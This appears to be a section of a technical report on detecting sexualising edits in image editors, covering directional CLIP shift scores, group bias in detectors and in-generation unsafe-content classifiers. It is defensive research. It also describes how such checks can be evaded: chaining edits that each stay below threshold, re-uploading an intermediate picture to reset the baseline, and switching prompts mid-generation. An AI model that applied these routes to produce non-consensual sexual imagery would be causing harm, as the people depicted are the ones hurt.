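Using a direction of change in CLIP's embedding space goes back to *StyleGAN-NADA* by Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), who drew on their earlier work on text-guided editing. They wanted to retrain an image generator using only words, for example to turn a generator of dogs into a generator of cats. The obvious method, which they call the global loss, rewards images whose embeddings are close to that of the word "cat". This loss depends only on the output image. In practice, training with it raised the CLIP score through small pixel changes instead of producing better cats. The global loss also did not reward variety, so the generator could produce the same cat every time.

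Their alternative keeps a frozen copy of the original generator and gives both copies the same random input. It then compares the change in the image with the change in the words:

ΔI = f(new image) − f(old image)

ΔT = f_text("cat") − f_text("dog")

L = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

This directional CLIP loss is 0 when the two changes are parallel and 2 when they are opposite. If the generator turned every dog into the same cat, the shifts would point in different directions and could not all be parallel to ΔT. Gal and colleagues also argue that the loss is harder to fool, because the pixel changes would have to fool CLIP on an endless variety of images. A detector lacks this advantage, because someone trying to evade it needs to succeed with only one picture.

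Without the "1 −", the same cosine measures whether an edit has done what the user asked. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, used this directional similarity to select training data for their editor. For each pair of captions they generated 100 pairs of images and discarded every pair that failed any of these tests:

- The CLIP similarity between the two images had to reach 0.75.
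- The similarity between image and caption had to reach 0.2.
- The directional similarity had to reach 0.2.

Brooks and colleagues kept at most four of the surviving pairs, those with the highest directional similarity. The filter therefore combined a limit on the size of the shift with a test of its direction. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity of at least 0.75 between the two images means that the shift is no longer than √(2 − 2 × 0.75), or about 0.71. They also used directional similarity to evaluate the finished editor, and found a trade-off between it and similarity to the input image, because an editor that follows the instruction more strongly preserves less of the photograph.

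In this work, a high score meant success, but for a safeguard, a high score along a sexual direction is a reason to block the edit. In a related setting, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already counted a low directional similarity as success. Their method, *DiffusionGuard*, adds faint noise to photographs so that malicious edits fail. The noise reduced the average similarity from 24.40 to 18.95 when the attacker edited the region they had prepared for. The edits were fabricated scenes, such as a celebrity being arrested, and not nudification.

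A safeguard could also compute its direction from text, by subtracting the embedding of "a clothed person" from that of "a nude person". This needs no sensitive images, but CLIP's embeddings of images are only modestly similar to those of their own captions. *Instruct-CLIP* (Chen, Sra and Sen, 2025) reports an average similarity of around 0.2. A direction computed from pairs of images avoids comparing images with text.

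Directional similarity also has known faults as a measure of editing. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Preserve or Modify?*, compared well-edited reference images with excessively edited ones. The excessive version scored higher in 63% of 100 cases from one benchmark and in 35.1% of 1,053 cases from another. Higher scores for more extreme edits are not a serious problem for a detector. It is more worrying that the measure often responded to parts of the picture that the edit had not targeted, since a change in the background could then raise or lower the score of an edit to someone's clothes.

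### An output score minus an input score

Writing out the projection gives a simple identity:

d · u = (f(y) − f(x)) · u = f(y) · u − f(x) · u

The term f(y) · u is an output score. It measures how far the finished picture lies along the concept direction, much as the Stable Diffusion safety checker measures how close a picture is to "nude". The term f(x) · u is the same score for the upload. A linear shift test is therefore an output classifier that the operator runs twice, subtracting one result from the other. One can also write the condition s ≥ τ as

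f(y) · u ≥ τ + f(x) · u

This is an ordinary output test whose threshold depends on the input photograph. The shift adds the input as a baseline but no new information about the output.

Subtracting the upload's score as a baseline removes errors that are the same in both pictures. Rando and colleagues found that the Stable Diffusion checker blocked harmless swimsuit pictures of Donald Trump but none of Joe Biden. If something about a person's appearance adds a fixed amount to the score, it adds that amount to the scores of both the upload and the result, so the subtraction cancels it. A constant offset in a linear classifier also cancels.

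Subtraction does not cancel errors that differ between the two pictures, and it can increase the total error. Suppose each picture's score has an error with variance σ², and the two errors have correlation c. The variance of the difference is then 2σ²(1 − c), which is smaller than σ² only if c is above 0.5. After a small retouch, the two pictures are nearly the same, so c should be high. After an edit that replaces the whole scene, c may be low, and the shift score could be noisier than the output score alone.

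Another consequence concerns edits made in stages. If a user edits x into y₁ and then y₁ into y₂, the scores add up:

(f(y₁) − f(x)) · u + (f(y₂) − f(y₁)) · u = (f(y₂) − f(x)) · u

A user could therefore reach a nude picture through several edits that each stay below τ. The operator can prevent this within a session by comparing every result with the first upload, but a user can reset that baseline by saving an intermediate picture and uploading it again.

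The identity also shows which scores use the photograph as a baseline. *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) presents several CLIP scores for steering an edit towards its target. One is directional similarity, and another is the contrastive score, which is the picture's similarity to the target caption minus its similarity to the source caption. For embeddings of length 1, the contrastive score equals f(y) · (t_target − t_source), where t is a caption's embedding. Despite the subtraction, it is an output score, because it does not use the original photograph.

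A safeguard can subtract any classifier's scores in this way, including those of a nudity detector that does not use CLIP. An operator that already runs a classifier on outputs only needs to run it on the upload too and save the score.

### Measures that do not reduce to a subtraction

Cosine similarity is different, because it also divides by the length of the shift:

cos(d, u) = [f(y) · u − f(x) · u] / ‖f(y) − f(x)‖

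The cosine's denominator depends on both pictures together, and the cosine can't be written as h(y) − h(x) for any output score h. Differences of that form add up over successive edits, as the projections do, but cosines don't. If two successive edits both point exactly along u, their cosines sum to 2, but the combined edit has a cosine of 1.

Cosine measures how closely a change aligns with u, regardless of the change's strength. Many editing tools now let users control strength directly. *FlowSlider* (Endo, Hao and Sumi, 2026) describes a slider meant to make an edit stronger while keeping its direction constant. The paper evaluates the slider with directional similarity and uses a separate distance between the images to measure how much has changed. With a perfect slider, the weakest and strongest edits would have the same cosine with u. The blocking rule therefore tests the projection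 first and uses the cosine only to decide between blocking and a closer look.

A learned change encoder replaces the fixed direction with a trained network. Instruct-CLIP extracts features from both pictures with DINOv2, subtracts the original's features from the edited picture's, and feeds the difference into a CLIP image encoder. It also adds the differences from DINOv2's intermediate layers at the corresponding layers of CLIP. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder so that its output matches the embedding of the written instruction. They used it to correct more than 120,000 examples in the InstructPix2Pix training data, where the instruction often did not fit the change. *EditCLIP* (2025) instead joins the two pictures and encodes them together.

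Instruct-CLIP starts with a subtraction but then applies nonlinear layers, so its output is not one picture's score minus another's. Such a network could in principle weigh a bare shoulder differently depending on what else changed, which a single direction cannot do. However, it needs training examples of the edits it is supposed to recognise. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on general editing data, and a version for sexualising edits would need a large collection of such edits.

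### Why size alone says little about harm

In the toy embedding of the first section, moving a clothed person outdoors produced as long a shift as an edit that also exposed skin. A small shift can also make a picture unsafe, as the image pairs in *SafetyPairs* show. Helbling and colleagues used the CLIP encoder of LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, to measure the similarity of the two pictures in each pair. For comparison, they matched images from an existing safety dataset with the most similar images from the opposite class. Their own pairs were considerably closer together, although one picture in each was safe and the other was not. LLaVA 1.5 also misclassified the closer pairs more often. The pairs cover nine categories of harm, so the encoder's weakness is not specific to nudity.

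Pixel-based measures of size do no better. Qiwei and colleagues found that two common ones, PSNR and SSIM, had correlations of only −0.16 and −0.18 with a score based on detected nudity and exposed skin. This evidence is indirect, because they compared two edited versions of a photograph, one made with protective noise and one without, rather than the photograph before and after an edit. The CLIP similarity between the picture and a prompt describing a naked person had a stronger correlation with the score, −0.55. CLIP embeddings therefore carry some information about nudity, but extracting it requires measuring along a direction.

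### Four edits with invented numbers

Any rule based only on exposure in the output makes two mistakes on the four edits described in the previous section. The example below applies the shift rule to those edits, using invented numbers. Suppose an embedding has three coordinates: exposed skin, outdoor scenery, and picture quality, which rises with good lighting and a clean surface. Suppose also that the nude pictures in the operator's matched pairs were better lit than the clothed ones, so the estimated direction is u = (0.8, 0, 0.6) instead of (1, 0, 0). This is a unit vector, since √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.

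For the photograph of a clothed person whom the editor puts in swimwear on a beach, the calculation is

d = (4, 6, 3) − (1, 2, 3) = (3, 4, 0)

s = 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 2.4

‖d‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5

s / ‖d‖ = 0.48

The operator sets τ = 2 and κ = 0.3, and the face remains recognisable in all four edits.

| Edit | f(x) | f(y) | Input score | Output score | s | Length of d | Cosine | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
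| Clothed photo stripped | (1, 2, 3) | (7, 2, 3) | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 6 | 0.80 | Blocks |
| Beach photo brightened | (4, 6, 2) | (4, 6, 3) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | Allows |
| Nude artwork restored | (7, 2, 1) | (7, 2, 5) | 6.2 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.60 | Blocks, wrongly |
| Clothed photo put in swimwear | (1, 2, 3) | (4, 6, 3) | 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.48 | Blocks |

The two beach pictures have the same output score, 5.0, but their original photographs scored 4.4 and 2.6, so their shift scores differ. The restored artwork even has a higher output score than the stripped photograph.

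The rule still blocks the restoration, although it reveals no additional skin. The museum employee's edit improved the picture quality by four units, which counts as movement towards nudity along the flawed direction. Changing the thresholds would not help. The restoration and the swimwear edit have the same score, so a τ above 2.4 would allow both. A κ between 0.48 and 0.60 would send the swimwear edit to the judge but still block the restoration.

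If the operator matches the pairs for lighting and obtains a better direction, u = (1, 0, 0), the four scores become 6, 0, 0 and 3, and τ = 2 gives the right decision each time. The flaw is easy to find in this example because the coordinates have names. With a real embedding, whose coordinates are unnamed, the operator would have to look for such flaws by running many harmless restorations, brightenings and changes of background through the detector.

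### Consent is not in the geometry

The blocking rule depends only on f(x), f(y), g(x), g(y) and a fixed direction. None of these contains information about who sent the request or what the person in the photograph agreed to. The rule therefore cannot distinguish a woman editing her own photograph from a stranger editing it, and a better encoder or more pairs would not change this.

An operator therefore has to handle consent through a policy separate from the measurement. For example, it could refuse all sexualising edits of recognisable people. This would also block people from making such edits to pictures of themselves, although few of the Grok users whom Fontana and colleagues counted claimed to be doing so. The share would be higher on a service made for adult self-portraits.

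The operator could also allow such edits for verified users and use the face encoder to compare the upload with a verified photograph of the account holder. A match would be evidence that the picture shows the account holder, but it would not prove that she made the request, since someone else might be using her account.

### The nearest published test

There appears to be no published test of this rule on sexualising edits. The closest work, *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (Kim, Baek and Park, 2026), addresses the case where a platform receives an edited picture without the original. Before a photograph is published, their software compresses its CLIP embedding into 100 bits and hides them in the picture as an invisible watermark. After an edit, the platform extracts the bits, reconstructs an approximate embedding of the original, and compares it with the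 embedding of the edited picture.

For the comparison, a small network maps both embeddings into a 64-dimensional space with a central point for each of the normal, violent and sexual classes. It computes the distance between the two pictures and how much closer the edit moved the picture to each central point. The second measure is again an output score minus an input score, but here the score is a distance instead of a projection.

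Kim and colleagues trace one edit through this system, using an ordinary picture to which InstructPix2Pix added violence. The edited picture was 4.65 units from the original and 2.3 units closer to the violent class, while its distance from the sexual class grew by 0.4. The network still classified the picture as normal, so in this case the direction of the shift revealed added violence that the classification did not.

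A test on one violent edit can't show how often the method works, and the false-positive rate can't be measured without a set of harmless edits. The watermark alone had already moved the picture by 1.98 units in representation space. The network's 98% accuracy is for sorting single images into news pictures, violent images and pornography, which is much easier than detecting that an edit has made someone's clothes more revealing. Kim and colleagues treat the measurements as advisory and want a human to review flagged edits.

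The operator of an image editor would have an easier task in one respect, because it already has the original photograph and does not need to reconstruct it. A test of the blocking rule would need both sexualising and harmless edits of the same photographs. It should also compare the rule with the simplest alternative given the identity above, which is to run an existing nudity classifier on the original and edited pictures and subtract one score from the other.

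## Do similar edits shift representations in the same direction?

A single concept direction works only if undressing different people moves the embedding in roughly the same direction. If the shifts pointed in unrelated directions, they would largely cancel when averaged, leaving mostly noise. An operator can test this on its own matched pairs before building a detector.

Suppose the operator has n pairs and rescales each shift to length 1. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the shifts of two different pairs. The average of the rescaled shifts then has a length R, where

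R² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · c

R equals the average cosine similarity between the individual shifts and the direction of their average. With 100 pairs, R is 0.1 if the shifts are unrelated (c = 0) and about 0.51 if c = 0.25. Moderate agreement between individual edits can be enough because averaging cancels much of what the pairs do not share.

There appears to be no published value of c for sexualising edits. The evidence comes from other kinds of edit, and much of it from encoders other than CLIP.

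### One linear map for many photographs

Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026), in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, tested whether one simple rule can predict how an edit changes the features of different photographs. They used 16,185 pictures of cars, 11,788 of birds, and a collection of bedroom scenes. They made simple edits, such as rotations, with ordinary software, and used Alibaba's Qwen editor for edits that depend on content, such as switching on a car's headlights.

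They studied three vision networks. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and SwinV2, a transformer, were both trained on labelled images. DINOv3 is a transformer trained without labels. Each network turns a picture into a grid of vectors. In the last stage of ConvNeXt, for example, the grid has 9 by 9 positions, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers.

For each edit, Krey and colleagues fitted a matrix W and a vector b so that

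x′ ≈ Wx + b

where x is a feature vector before the edit and x′ the vector after it. The same W and b apply at every position and to every photograph. The researchers compared this linear map with three more flexible models, the largest of which was a small transformer that uses the whole grid. They then reconstructed pictures from the predicted features and compared them with the real edits.

| Kind of edit | Examples | How well the linear map worked |
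|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Rotation, greyscale, hue shift | Reliably in most cases |
| Colour of one part | Blue car body, red wheel rims, blue bedding | Among the most reliable |
| Lighting | Headlights or lamps switched on | Mainly in the later layers |
| Added object | Police lights, teddy bear | Mainly in the deepest layers of ConvNeXt and SwinV2 |
| Pose | Bird opening its beak or preening | Varied from picture to picture |
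| Solid square over part of the picture | Red, green, blue or yellow square | Often failed |

For ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the linear map often did nearly as well as the flexible models on photographs that weren't used to fit it. Results for DINOv3 were less consistent. The standard for success was generous, since the vision-language judge was told to accept any compact shape on the bed as a possible teddy bear.

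### A shared map is not a shared direction

A linear map can predict an edit perfectly even when the edit moves different pictures in opposite directions. Suppose a toy embedding has two numbers. The first runs from blue (negative) to red (positive), and the second measures brightness. Converting a picture of a red car to greyscale moves it from (3, 1) to (0, 1), a shift of (−3, 0). Converting a picture of a blue car moves it from (−3, 1) to (0, 1), a shift of (3, 0). The average shift is zero, so it gives no direction for the edit, but a linear map that sets the first number to 0 and leaves the second unchanged predicts both results exactly.

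In general, the shift under a linear map is

d = Wx + b − x = (W − I)x + b

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The shift is the same for every possible x only if W equals I.

Krey and colleagues tested that special case by replacing the map with a constant offset, x′ = x + δ. The offset failed to reproduce several types of manipulation. They show this with example pictures but don't report error rates or the offset's cosine similarity with individual shifts. The test is also stricter than a detector requires, because a constant offset fixes the length of the shift as well as its direction. A detector can work with shifts of different lengths as long as harmful edits move far enough along u.

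They also used the last stage of ConvNeXt to measure how well the linear map predicted the direction of each picture's shift. For rotations and greyscale, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual shifts was about 0.82 to 0.87. It was much lower for local changes such as masking and object removal, but they give no figures for these. The transformer showed a similar pattern, so a more flexible model did not solve the problem. We cannot get c from these numbers, because they compare each picture's predicted shift with its actual shift, and the prediction can differ from one picture to the next.

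They do suggest a different detector. An operator could fit a map to sexualising edits, use it to predict how such an edit would shift a particular upload, and compare the actual shift with the prediction. The expected direction could then differ for each photograph. Fitting the map takes little computation, since ridge regression, a standard closed-form method, performed about as well as the trained linear map. But for vectors of 1,024 numbers, W has more than a million entries, compared with 1,024 for a single direction, so the map would probably need many more examples. Its low accuracy on local edits is also discouraging, because changes to clothing are usually local.

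An intermediate option is to use a few directions. When Krey and colleagues kept only the strongest components of W, the reconstructed pictures often showed the edit, and the remaining components mostly added detail. In some pictures, the edit was clearer with fewer components. However, they decomposed W itself. The shift comes from W − I, whose components could behave differently.

If the linear map is accurate, it also shows how the choice of calibration photographs affects the direction. Let x̄ be the average feature vector of those photographs before editing. Their average shift is m = (W − I)x̄ + b, and the shift of any other photograph is

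d = m + (W − I)(x − x̄)

The last term is the error from treating every shift as the average shift. It is zero for a photograph with average features and can grow the less a photograph resembles the calibration set. A direction estimated from studio portraits may therefore work poorly on beach snapshots, even if it fits the portraits well.

### From car paint to clothing

Changing the colour or transparency of a garment resembles repainting a car, since both alter the surface but keep the outline, and the results are most encouraging for this kind of edit. Removing a garment is more like removing a car's side mirrors, and object removal had low directional agreement. Changing a pose resembles the bird edits, where the results varied. All three kinds of change occur in the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues counted.

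Clothing is also harder than any of these examples. Cars have much the same parts in the same places, while garments fold, overlap and hide a body that the editor has to generate, so two edits of the same photograph can produce different bodies. But an outfit may fill most of a portrait, far more of the picture than a side mirror does.

The detector also uses a single vector for the whole image, while Krey and colleagues used a grid of vectors. If a network averages its grid into one vector, an edit that changes 8 of 81 positions moves that vector only about a tenth as far as the same change at all 81 would. Cropping both pictures to the person before encoding them should help by removing background that dilutes the change.

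None of the three networks is CLIP. *EditCLIP* aims to improve image editing, but it contains some of the most direct evidence for CLIP. Its benchmark combines 257 before-and-after examples with 124 other photographs to make 1,277 test cases. In each case, an editing model applies the example's change to a new photograph, and one of the scores compares the CLIP shifts of the two edits. The paper defines this score as a cosine similarity but marks lower values as better, so the figures are presumably 1 minus the cosine. They range from 0.710 for InstructPix2Pix, which received a written instruction, to 0.906 for the weakest model.

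On that reading, the average cosine was 0.29 for InstructPix2Pix and 0.09 for the weakest editor. If c were 0.29, R would be about 0.54 for a large set, which is well above chance but far from perfect agreement. Failed edits lower these averages, so successful edits alone might have a higher average. The paper gives no comparable figure for pairs of unrelated edits, which a detector would need to distinguish from related ones.

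### Excessive edits and irrelevant regions

Directional CLIP similarity often scores an excessive edit higher than a good one. In *Preserve or Modify?*, Kim and colleagues made the excessive edits by giving a text-to-image model only the target description, not the original photograph. They also made an almost unedited version of each photograph. Directional similarity ranked the good edit above both alternatives in 35.0% of cases from one benchmark and 60.1% from the other. Random guessing would achieve about 33%.

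The face check in the blocking rule guards against the same weakness, since a picture of an unrelated nude person could also have a high projection.

The measure's other known fault is that it responds to areas the edit did not target. This is harder to correct. Kim and colleagues found the problem using relevance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a score. They show only example maps, so we don't know how often the problem occurs.

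Their alternative, AugCLIP, estimates the smallest shift that would turn the original into a picture matching the target. GPT-4V lists visual attributes of the original and the target, and the software finds a boundary between the two lists in CLIP's space. If w·x + b = 0 describes that boundary, the smallest shift that reaches it is

v = −((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) · w

AugCLIP's software fits a new boundary for each photograph and target description, so the direction and length of this shift vary from case to case. The length should also vary for edits that expose the body. Turning a picture of a person in a winter coat into a swimsuit picture should require a larger shift than starting with a person in shorts, so a fixed threshold may catch the first edit and miss the second. AugCLIP ranked the good edit first in 57.0% and 88.9% of cases, but extracting the attributes takes several seconds per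 edit, which removes much of the shift's speed advantage over a vision-language judge.

### Learning to encode the change

Learned change encoders can process both pictures together before reducing the edit to a single vector. EditCLIP stacks the original and edited pictures as additional colour channels and passes them through a modified CLIP image encoder. During training, the text encoder stays fixed, and the image encoder learns to place each pair close to its written instruction and far from other instructions. EditCLIP was trained on about 313,000 examples from InstructPix2Pix, most of which change the style or add or replace objects.

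In example maps, EditCLIP's attention concentrates on the edited region, while the original CLIP's is spread over the picture. EditCLIP's scores for comparing edits of different photographs also agree better with human ratings of edit quality, with a correlation of 0.372, against 0.240 for scores based on ordinary CLIP shifts. For ratings of how well the rest of the picture was preserved, the correlations were 0.157 and −0.023 respectively. All of these correlations are low, and they concern the quality of an edit, not whether it is harmful.

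Instruct-CLIP, whose encoder starts from the difference between DINOv2 features, shows that this approach can detect when an instruction does not match a change. For example, it replaced the instruction "make the waves into a hurricane" with one about adding a lightning storm to the sky. Chen and colleagues then used the corrected data and the encoder to retrain InstructPix2Pix. In a study, 104 participants preferred the new editor in 29.7% of comparisons and the old one in 11.9%, and judged the rest as ties. This is indirect evidence about the encoder, since the study compared editors and did not measure how often the encoder recognises a particular kind of edit.

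The training data are a problem for a safeguard because the InstructPix2Pix examples contain few removals or deformations, and Grok's users asked for both, to remove clothes and enlarge body parts. EditCLIP fails to reproduce either kind of edit, and the editor that Chen and colleagues trained sometimes fails to remove objects. Neither project tested its encoder on sexualising edits.

### The size of a shift depends on the encoder

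A change that barely alters what a picture shows can completely alter one representation and hardly affect another. Fu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured this on generated pictures in *CHORD*, a study of watermarks for autoregressive image generators, which represent a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They altered 400 pictures, converted them back into tokens, and counted how many tokens had changed. They also used DINOv2 and CLIP to compare the original and altered versions of 200 pictures.

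The last column below gives the approximate length of the CLIP shift, which follows from the average similarity when embeddings have length 1.

| Change | Tokens changed | DINOv2 similarity | CLIP similarity | CLIP shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation adjusted | 10.0% | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.13 |
| 5% cropped | 85.4% | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.24 |
| Rotated by 5° | 95.7% | 0.934 | 0.943 | 0.34 |
| Strong WebP compression | 63.2% | 0.870 | 0.841 | 0.56 |
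| Partly regenerated by Stable Diffusion | Not given | 0.578 | 0.870 | 0.51 |
| Replaced by an unrelated picture | 100% | 0.030 | 0.669 | 0.81 |

A rotation of five degrees changes nearly every token, so counting changed tokens would make the rotated picture seem almost new. Yet its DINOv2 and CLIP representations remain very similar to the original's. In CLIP's space, strong compression moves a picture further than partly regenerating it does, and more than two thirds of the distance to an unrelated picture. But in DINOv2's space, compression causes a much smaller change than regeneration.

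An operator therefore has to set thresholds separately for each encoder. It should also encode both pictures at the same size and with the same compression, because differences in either could cause much of the measured shift.

### Estimating a direction from matched pictures

The average of the shifts in a set of pairs equals the average unsafe embedding minus the average safe embedding. The pairing does not change that arithmetic, but it makes the estimate more precise. Suppose irrelevant content, such as the background, contributes a variance of σ² to one number of each embedding, and the contributions to the two pictures in a pair have correlation h. With n pairs, the error of the average has the variance

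2σ²(1 − h) / n

For pairs of unrelated pictures, h is 0. If the pictures in each pair differ only in one detail and h is 0.9, 30 pairs give the same precision as 300 unrelated pairs. This matters for nudity, where an operator has good reason to keep few sensitive images.

*SafetyPairs* shows how to make such pictures. Helbling and colleagues started with unsafe images that had written explanations of why they were unsafe. GPT-4o turned each explanation into an edit instruction of fewer than 15 words, and FLUX.1 Kontext applied it four times from different random starting points. GPT-4o also wrote about five yes-or-no questions to check what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. A picture passed only if every answer was right. If all four attempts failed, the software tried a new instruction, up to three times in total. The process took about three days on four data-centre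 graphics processors.

The definition of "safe" limits what a detector can learn from these pairs. The nudity policy forbids explicit nudity and visible genitalia, which it defines to include exposed breasts. Adding a swimsuit to a nude body could therefore make an unsafe picture safe. A direction estimated from such pairs would represent the change between swimwear and nudity, and might miss the change from everyday clothes to swimwear. Some labels may also be wrong. In one of the examples given to GPT-4o, the safe version replaces an attacker's knife with a baseball bat, but he is still cornering a frightened man.

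Helbling and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on the individual pictures. The models were 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate than on ordinary pictures from the source dataset, and their most common mistake was calling both pictures in a pair safe. GPT-4o identified only 39.2% of the unsafe pictures. These results show how little the pictures in a pair differ, but they don't measure how well a comparison would work, because the models judged one picture at a time.

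Another of their experiments is closer to estimating a direction. They trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of CLIP, DINOv2 and two other encoders, using between 2 and 32 examples per class. Such a classifier learns one weight for each number in the embedding, and the weights form a direction. Adding the edited safe versions to the training data improved the classification of new pictures, so matched pictures helped to find a better direction when examples were scarce. The researchers did not publish the cosine similarity between the shifts of different pairs, which would have given a value for c, but anyone with the 1,510 pairs and an image encoder could calculate it in minutes.

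### Why errors may differ between groups

Matching removes differences in lighting and background, but it cannot remove the encoder's own associations with undressed bodies. Robert Wolfe, Yiwei Yang, Bill Howe and Aylin Caliskan studied these associations in 2023 in nine models trained the same way as CLIP. They used standardised photographs of fully and partly clothed women showing emotions. The models associated the fully clothed women more strongly with emotion, with effect sizes above 0.8 standard deviations for anger and above 0.5 for sadness. A captioning system built on CLIP mentioned emotion less than half as often when the women were partly clothed.

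A direction estimated from clothed and unclothed women may therefore also point towards less emotion. An edit that only turns a smile into a neutral expression could then raise the score. Wolfe and colleagues also found that the models associated sexual descriptions more with pictures of female scientists, doctors and executives than with pictures of men in the same jobs. Subtracting the upload's score removes this bias if the edit leaves it unchanged. But an edit that replaces a lab coat with an ordinary dress may change the bias, which could depend on the clothes.

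Generated training pictures can introduce further bias. In another 2023 study, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts describing people, covering 27 nationalities. A detector for sexual content gave higher scores to the pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women than to those of women of other nationalities. If an operator used such a generator to make its matched pairs, the supposedly safe pictures of these women might already be sexualised. The shifts from these pictures to their harmful counterparts would then be shorter and contribute less to the average.

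Even perfectly matched pairs can give unequal results if one group dominates the set. Suppose the first number in a toy embedding measures exposed skin and the second measures the lightness of the visible surface. Undressing a light-skinned person shifts the embedding by (3, 1), and undressing a dark-skinned person shifts it by (3, −1). If 90% of the pairs show light-skinned people, the average shift is (3, 0.8), and its direction is about (0.97, 0.26). The two edits then score 3.16 and 2.64, although they expose the same amount of skin. With a threshold of 3, the detector would block the first and miss the second.

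A balanced set would give the direction (1, 0) and a score of 3 for both edits. With a real embedding, balancing by skin tone alone may not be enough, since body shape, age and style of dress could have similar effects. An overall error rate can also hide the problem. In the toy example, on a test set with the same 90% majority, the detector would catch 90% of harmful edits but miss every harmful edit of a dark-skinned person. The operator therefore has to measure missed edits and false alarms separately for each group.

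## Reading the shift while the image is being generated

The operator can compute an edit-shift score only after the picture is finished, when a sexualised picture of someone may already exist on its servers. But a diffusion model also computes many internal numbers at every step, and several research groups have tested whether these can be used to detect an unsafe picture before it is complete. They tested text-to-image generators, which start from a written prompt without a photograph, so applying the results to editing is an inference.

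### Why the outcome shows early

At every step, the network's prediction implies a complete picture. The first section gave the formula for models that predict noise. For models that predict a velocity, the noisy latent is the mixture

z_σ = (1 − σ) · z₀ + σ · ε

where σ falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0, and the velocity is v = ε − z₀. Subtracting σ times the predicted velocity v̂ gives an estimate of the clean latent:

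ẑ₀ = z_σ − σ · v̂

Suppose one number of the clean latent is 2, the noise is −1, and σ is 0.8. The noisy value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. The estimate is −0.4 − 0.8 × (−3) = 2, which matches the clean value even though the mixture was four fifths noise. In practice, the network has to predict the velocity. Early on, many pictures are compatible with the same noisy latent, so the prediction blends them and the estimate is blurry.

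Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly the estimate approaches the finished picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, which ran for 50 steps, the CLIP similarity between the two passed 0.90 with 15 steps left and 0.95 with 10 left. Fu and colleagues measured 0.669 for unrelated pictures, so 0.90 is close but not a match. A faithful preview is therefore available only in the last third of the process. A detector can work sooner because it has to establish only that a body is nude, not what the face or the wallpaper looks like.

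The first step of image generation can determine some of what appears in the finished picture. In an example from *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) ran the first step with a prompt about a girl covered in blood and all the remaining steps with a prompt about a dog on grass, and the finished picture still contained blood.

That is a single example, and later steps can also change the content. In one of Han and Lee's tests, an attacker switched from a harmless prompt to a sexual one after 35 of the 50 steps and added an optimised disturbance to the latent. About 65% of the resulting pictures were unsafe. A detector that checks only at step 15 would miss this attack, although users of a hosted service normally can't change the prompt or the latent during generation.

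### Detectors that classify the unfinished picture

The simplest signal is the predicted noise. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50, flattens it into a vector, and passes it to a small neural network. The method is called In-Generation Detection (IGD). The network was trained on 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs and 1,400 prompts from I2P, a seven-category collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. On average, IGD correctly classified 92.45% of the test prompts, which included prompts that attackers had reworded to get past text filters.

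The false-positive rate is less certain. With a threshold that catches 95% of the unsafe prompts, IGD blocked 16.78% of the harmless ones on average. But the rate was 26% for one sample of sexual prompts from I2P and 6% for another, so samples of 100 or 200 prompts are too small to estimate the rate reliably.

IGD's labels were also assigned to prompts rather than to the pictures generated from them. When Liu and colleagues generated ten pictures from each I2P prompt, only 32% of the pictures were unsafe. Some of IGD's accuracy may therefore come from recognising the style of I2P prompts, which differs from that of photo captions.

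Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling the finished pictures. They generated ten pictures from each of 7,640 prompts, 76,400 in total, and used a vision-language model to label each one. The same prompt often produced both safe and unsafe pictures, depending on the random starting noise, so a prompt filter can't separate them.

The Wukong detector uses features from inside the network at step 10. It reuses the trained weights of one of the generator's attention layers but replaces the prompt with seven fixed concepts, such as "sexual" and "violence". This picks out regions of the unfinished picture that match an unsafe concept, and a small trained network turns the result into a probability for each category.

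Liu and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random unsafe picture scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Wukong reached 0.955 on the researchers' own test set and 0.877 on I2P, compared with 0.783 and 0.818 for OpenAI's moderation tool, which received only the prompt. On three sets of adversarial prompts, Wukong scored between 0.83 and 0.92. It took about 1.9 seconds to reach a decision, while generating and checking a full picture took more than 10. The researchers describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but they did not run an image filter on the same pictures.

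IGD and Wukong both depend on one generator's internal format. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, instead convert the noisy latent into a rough picture, so that a single classifier can serve many generators. The usual decoder is too slow to run repeatedly, so they replaced it with a linear map:

x̂ = Wz + b

Fitting W and b for a generator took as few as 100 examples, and the resulting pictures were still recognisable at only 128 pixels wide. FlowGuard removes the finest detail, which is mostly noise, and passes the rest to an image classifier. The classifier was trained first on nearly finished pictures and later on noisier ones.

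At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators used in training. On four others, for which the researchers fitted only a new linear map, it was between 0.74 and 0.88. On two of these four, Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, FlowGuard caught only about two thirds of the unsafe pictures. An ordinary classifier for unsafe images flagged every picture at this stage, safe or unsafe. The paper does not compare FlowGuard with IGD or Wukong.

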